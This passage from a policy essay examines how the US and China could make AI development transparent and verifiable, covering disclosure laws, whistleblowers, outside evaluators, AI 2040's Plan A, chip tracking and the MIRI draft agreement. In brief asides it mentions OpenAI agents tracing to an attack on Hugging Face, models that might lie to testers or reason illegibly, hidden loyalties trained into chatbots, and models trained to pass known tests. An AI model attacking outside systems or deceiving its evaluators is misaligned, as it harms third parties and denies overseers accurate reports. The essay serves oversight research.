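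Intentions matter most in a trust dilemma. Good evidence that the rival will hold back can persuade a state to hold back too, even if the state learns nothing new about the rival's models. But if the evidence shows that the rival intends to race, knowing more would not help the two sides cooperate.

Intentions are also the hardest of these to observe, and leaders can change their minds. Checks on an agreement would require the two sides to reach one first, but Katzke and Futerman think they would help because each side would see if the other broke the agreement, so neither could expect to gain a secret lead.

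Organic transparency reveals much more about a rival's lead than about its precautions or intentions. The published weights of GLM-5.2, for example, could not show whether Z.ai would stop work on its next model if that model turned out to be dangerous.

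## Can openness be widened on purpose, and what would still need formal verification?

Either government could make its AI work more open without waiting for the other, by requiring companies to publish more or letting researchers travel more freely. Bolder proposals, such as bringing foreign evaluators into laboratories or making almost all AI research public, need an agreement. Each side would then want to check that the other was not withholding anything.

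### Publishing tests and incidents

The least demanding proposal is a law requiring developers to publish their safety tests with each frontier model and report serious incidents soon after they happen. American companies have published details of their models before. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, for example, described the model's design and training data at length. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes measures to give the US government and the public a better view of AI research done by AI systems.

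The law would also need a deadline. Two weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained to Lawfare that the company was releasing only a few details at a time. If OpenAI had owed the public a full account by then, engineers in both countries could have started checking their own agents for the same fault three weeks earlier.

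Published results still come from the developer, which can choose tests that its model passes. Unless the weights are also public, a foreign laboratory has to trust the developer's account.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees may know things that no published test would show, such as an undisclosed training run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rate whistleblower programmes as fairly simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

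If n people know and each has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 200 people know about a project and each has a 1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 87%. It falls to 18% if only 20 people know, or if each of the 200 is ten times less likely to talk. These numbers are invented. A government that wanted to hide a project would keep the team small and choose people it trusted, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth in the cases that matter most.

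Each government can protect employees who report dangers to its own regulators, but either would probably treat reporting to the rival government as spying. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, confidential channels for reporting breaches of an agreement, and consider how to protect the people who use them from their own state. A Chinese engineer could use such a channel legally only if Beijing had accepted it, and might still fear retaliation.

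### Keeping researchers in contact

On The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz says that employees of frontier companies told him they would love to visit China but thought it too dangerous. Others, who hoped to work in government, feared that a trip would keep them from getting a security clearance. He suggests that the president announce that a visit will not count against an applicant.

That may go slightly too far, because intelligence services do try to recruit visitors. But investigators could ask whom a person met instead of treating the trip itself as suspicious. Either government could issue more visas to researchers without waiting for the other, and Beijing could stop requiring some of its best-known AI people to get official approval before they travel.

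### Keeping the technology similar

Labenz is more worried that the two countries' AI will become so different that neither can judge what the other has. Both now build similar models on similar hardware, so each can understand what the other publishes. He calls this "mutual legibility" and thinks Americans greatly undervalue it.

He expects the divergence to start with chips. Engineers adapt their algorithms to the hardware they have, and most companies still use the same basic design, the transformer, partly because engineers have spent years tuning chips and software to suit it. If China moves entirely to Huawei's chips, its engineers may find that another design works better on them. After some years, especially if AI speeds up the research and Chinese companies stop publishing, Americans might not know what type of AI they were facing. Either side could then wrongly believe it was far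 ahead and act on that belief, or race because it feared the worst.

When Labenz asked people in China whether this worried them, they said "not yet", but that they would worry once Chinese chips were good enough for the country to proceed entirely on its own. He also thinks China would keep secrets better than the United States in that case, because many more Chinese people live in America and read English than Americans live in China and read Chinese.

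He proposes that the United States sell China chips in return for manufacturing in America and Chinese knowledge of batteries, solar power and robotics. He does not expect this to make China dependent, since China will build its own chip industry anyway, but he thinks some shared hardware would keep the two countries' technologies developing along the same path. He would also like joint research centres in somewhere like Switzerland or Singapore, where American and Chinese scientists would work on computers that both countries control.

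Labenz is probably right that not recognising a rival's technology would be more frightening than being a few months behind. But recognising it depends less on chips than he suggests. If a developer publishes the weights of a model trained on Huawei's chips, the model can still run on Nvidia's, though perhaps slowly, and testers can still ask it to write malicious code. More would be lost if Chinese companies stopped publishing, which they could do whatever chips they used. Selling chips would also help China catch up, and in some race models, close rivals who can see each other take more risks. His joint centres would avoid most of this problem because they would maintain a shared understanding without handing over many chips.

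### Letting evaluators in

Outside evaluators can learn things that a company would not think to publish, but today they see less than one might expect. METR recently examined the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in Planned Obsolescence that METR sent the companies written questions, each of which needed an obvious link to the risk. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said theirs did not, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

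Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything before METR shared them. For months only a handful of METR's staff could see everything. A friend of Cotra's said it was like checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of getting the blueprints. METR has also placed an evaluator inside a company, and Cotra hopes to do much more of this.

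Labenz suggests an "auditor's bill of rights" to give evaluators deeper access. An AI model would read a company's internal records inside a sealed computing environment and pass only its conclusions to the auditor, so no person outside the company would see the trade secrets. He imagines that governments might one day let an AI review their leaders' conversations in the same way and assure the other side that nobody was planning an attack. But leaders who were planning one could avoid detection by discussing it where the AI had no access.

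A company can invite an outside evaluator such as METR without any treaty, and it can withdraw the invitation. A government can likewise adopt disclosure laws or visa rules by itself and later repeal them. Transparency stops being organic when one government gains a right to inspect, on terms the other has accepted, and can treat a refusal as a breach. A Chinese evaluator's visit to an American laboratory would still be organic if the evaluator came as a guest, but it would be part of a negotiated system if Beijing could insist on it.

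### Publishing nearly all research

The most open proposal is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs. It presents an imagined history of the next fourteen years as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its Plan A, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The plan's foundation is "total research transparency". All new frontier research and training would take place in special data centres, with auditors from the United States, China and perhaps countries such as Singapore. The auditors would make sure each company recorded and published its work, including code, model designs and experimental results. Anyone could buy time on the machines and run experiments on the newest models.

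The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data. People's conversations with chatbots would remain as private as they are now, because separate data centres would handle them. The connections between the chips in those data centres would be too slow to train a large model efficiently.

Kokotajlo mainly wants to prevent loss of control and an extreme concentration of power. A company gains little by racing to find a better method if its competitors will see the method at once. Smaller companies and other countries could also catch up. And a company would find it hard to train a hidden loyalty into a chatbot that 100 million people use, since outsiders could examine every step of the training.

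Cotra likes the proposal mainly because scientists would not have to know in advance which facts matter. They could look around, argue in public and work out which practices are dangerous. Enforcing a rule would then be easy, because researchers at rival companies would be watching and would have a strong incentive to report violations. But she calls the proposal "a very tall order" because it would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects governments to settle for something weaker that relies on outside auditors.

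### Why Plan A still needs inspectors

Publishing everything that happens in the research data centres does not reveal what happens on computers elsewhere. Plan A therefore assumes that both countries will cheat if they can. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, explains the safeguards in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, then move them to sites that both could inspect.

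The plan estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive. The decade figure can be roughly checked against Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, a guess that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times faster. A project with 1.5% of the chips would then be about seven times slower than one with all of them, so work that would otherwise take two years would take about fifteen. If research speed depends less on computing power than he guesses, the hidden project would be faster.

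Openness makes this problem worse, because a hidden project could read everyone else's research. By the plan's very rough guess, about two-thirds of algorithmic improvements would leak under total research transparency, compared with 14% if researchers lived and worked inside sealed sites. The plan accepts the leaks on the grounds that bad regulation is more worrying than hidden projects.

They also prepare for the agreement to collapse. By then the world might have a hundred times as many chips as at the start, and by Kokotajlo's rule a new race would be about ten times faster. So each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them. In Labenz's version, American centres go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada. This would limit a sudden race but also give both sides an easy target in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

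Supporters call the scheme "trustless". Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both countries would still have to trust the initial chip count, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. He adds that many of the systems do not exist yet, which Plan A acknowledges. Algorism calls Plan A the best blueprint anyone has published but thinks its weakest point is human behavior rather than the technology. Both criticisms seem fair, because checks can show that a government has broken a promise but can't give it a lasting reason to keep its promises.

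### Misuse, theft and lost profits

The most obvious objection to publishing so much is that a terrorist group or a hidden military project could use the published methods to build a dangerous model. Plan A's supporters can answer that methods are not enough, because training a strong model also takes thousands of chips, which governments would be tracking. That answer gets weaker every year as better methods reduce the number of chips needed. The plan deals with this by limiting which new methods anyone may develop, so it needs strict regulation as well as openness.

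Theft of the weights is a separate danger, since a thief could run a stolen model immediately without training anything. The plan would cap the data leaving each research site at about one megabyte a second. That is slow for a busy laboratory, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could still get out in under twelve days. The cap therefore helps only if someone also examines the outgoing data, and the plan would copy all of it to a public database for this purpose.

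Companies would also lose money. If competitors can use an improvement immediately, companies have little reason to spend billions looking for one. Investment in research would probably fall, even though companies could still compete on price, service and the number of chips they own, and could still charge for access because the weights stay secret. Kokotajlo partly intends this, because he wants companies to stop racing, but a government that counts on AI for economic growth may see it as a serious drawback.

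A company might also avoid research that could make it look bad. An engineer may hesitate to investigate whether a model lies to its testers if reporters will see the result the same day. Under Plan A, outsiders could help by running the experiment themselves, though they might not know where to look.

Milder forms of openness avoid most of these difficulties. A law on incident reports gives terrorists little help and harms companies mainly by embarrassing them, but it does not reveal hidden projects.

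### What formal verification adds

Baker and colleagues divide verification into questions about declared and undeclared work. For declared work, they ask whether a laboratory trained a model the way it says it did, and whether the model has the properties it should. For undeclared work, they ask whether the declared projects account for all the computing in known data centres, and whether anyone has a secret data centre.

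Most proposals start with chips. United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have a great deal of it. Algorithms and data, by contrast, are easy to copy and hide. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check what the chips are doing, and they would use several at once:

| Method | What it would do | Main weakness |
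|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Record what each chip has run | Each side must trust the other's chip makers |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Compare the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate how much computing took place | Someone must also rerun part of the work on trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | They fail if few people know and all are loyal |
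| Interviews with staff | Reveal contradictions | People can lie successfully |
| Intelligence work | Look for undeclared sites and projects | The other side cannot easily check the findings |

Suppose power readings suggest that a data centre's 10,000 chips were busy 90% of the time over 30 days, but inspectors find that the declared work needed only 60%. The unexplained 30% comes to 90,000 chip-days, or about 2.2 million chip-hours, more than three-quarters of what DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its V3 model. Inspectors would have good reason to ask the operator for an explanation, though it might be an innocent one, such as inefficient code.

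The inspectors also need to examine the work without stealing it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that uses cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string does not reveal the file, but anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it is the same one.

Under one proposed scheme, a Chinese laboratory's hardware would produce commitments while it trained a model. The laboratory would later send the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries had helped to build and guard. The centre would first check the data against the commitments, so that the laboratory could not substitute harmless data. It would then run American tests on the data and release only the results. This would keep the model secret from the Americans and the tests secret from the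 laboratory, which therefore could not train the model to pass them.

### How ready are the methods?

Harack and colleagues judged whether states could verify several kinds of agreement today, and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming, for example, that countries can train large models across many small sites and that militaries will use AI for secret work.

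| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

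By this assessment, the joint research centres that Labenz wants are among the easiest arrangements to verify, while verifying limits on training is several years away. Military AI will probably still be hard to verify then, because no army wants a rival to inspect the software in its drones.

How soon verification could be ready depends partly on where the checking takes place. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips within several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take years, because Nvidia and Huawei might have to cooperate and the world would then have to replace much of its hardware. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They expect that a determined state could get around either kind until researchers solve a long list of problems, and that only methods that rely on people could give some assurance with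 little preparation. Their report is a RAND working paper without formal peer review, and nobody has yet tried the full system on a real data centre.

Some verification technology does work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AISI and OpenMined, a non-profit. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that lets a program process data without showing the data to the program's owner. Each organisation could inspect the code before it ran on private information from more than one of them. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but is not confident it would keep out determined American or Chinese hackers. The partners were also from friendly countries and had little reason to cheat each other.

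The next step is to let people attack such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for a team of testers who control their own test plan and publish failures as well as successes. Amodo builds a device of this kind, so it benefits if the field grows, but buyers should welcome these conditions too. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Engineers could prepare them long before the two governments agreed on anything to verify.

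### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears superintelligence could wipe out humanity, has drafted one of the most demanding agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

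The proposed agreement would measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and would be monitored, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so no one could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models.

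Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the upper limit. They would reach the lower limit in 18 days. An unmonitored group could therefore break the rule on approval quite easily, but it would struggle to train a forbidden model unless it joined many small clusters together.

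Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the monitoring threshold. The same sixteen chips could train it in about a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and check that permitted training uses only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

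Counting operations alone would not be enough. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such totals reveal little about whether a state is complying, particularly if it is trying to hide something. But restrictions on research are much more intrusive than limits on chips, and a government could find other uses for a list of people barred from studying certain subjects. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, could leak sensitive information and gives up the American lead. They think racing to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule and is worse in most other respects.

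They also accept that neither government is willing to sign it now. Their plan starts with confidence-building and transparency measures and adds restrictions later. Those first steps would be useful even to people who reject the final agreement. But the chips keep spreading in the meantime, which will make it harder to find them all later.

### Will the warning come in time?

Accurate information is of little use if it arrives too late. Suppose a secret project needs six months to succeed, and the other government needs three months to respond. If rumours, missing papers and satellite pictures took four months to add up to a convincing warning, the government would be ready after seven months, one month too late. If inspectors reported the project after one month, the government would be ready after four, with two months to spare.

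In general, a warning helps if

time to detect + time to respond ≤ time the project needs.

With these invented numbers, open signals are good enough for any project that takes at least seven months. Inspections lower that minimum to four months. If AI sped up the work so that the project took only three months, even a warning after one month would come too late, and the government would have to respond faster instead. It might do so by deciding in advance whom to call and which computer systems to protect first.

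Inspectors can also report only on places they visit. If there is a 70% chance that the project is at a site they cover, the government gets its early warning 70% of the time. Otherwise it has to wait four months for the open signals, unless a whistleblower or a spy reports the project sooner.

### Which method can support which claim?

FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one tool among several, and the same applies to most of the methods here. A method that settles one question may be nearly useless for another. Proving that something exists is much easier than proving that it doesn't, so the last claim in the table is the hardest to support.

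| Claim | What openness can show | What formal verification can add |
|---|---|---|
| A model exists | Published weights or a product on sale prove it. For an unreleased model there may be only leaks. | A declaration with commitments can confirm a model that its owner admits to having. |
| A developer ran a safety test | A report gives the developer's word. Outsiders can repeat the test if the weights are public. | Agreed code can run on the private model and release only the result. Partners have demonstrated the basic technique, but not between rivals. |
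| A country is keeping to a training limit | Papers, accounts and satellite pictures allow a rough estimate. | Devices on cables, power meters and partial reruns could check known sites, probably after a few years of serious work. |
| No secret project exists | Silence and satellite pictures can lower suspicion slightly. | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence can lower it much further, but never to zero. |
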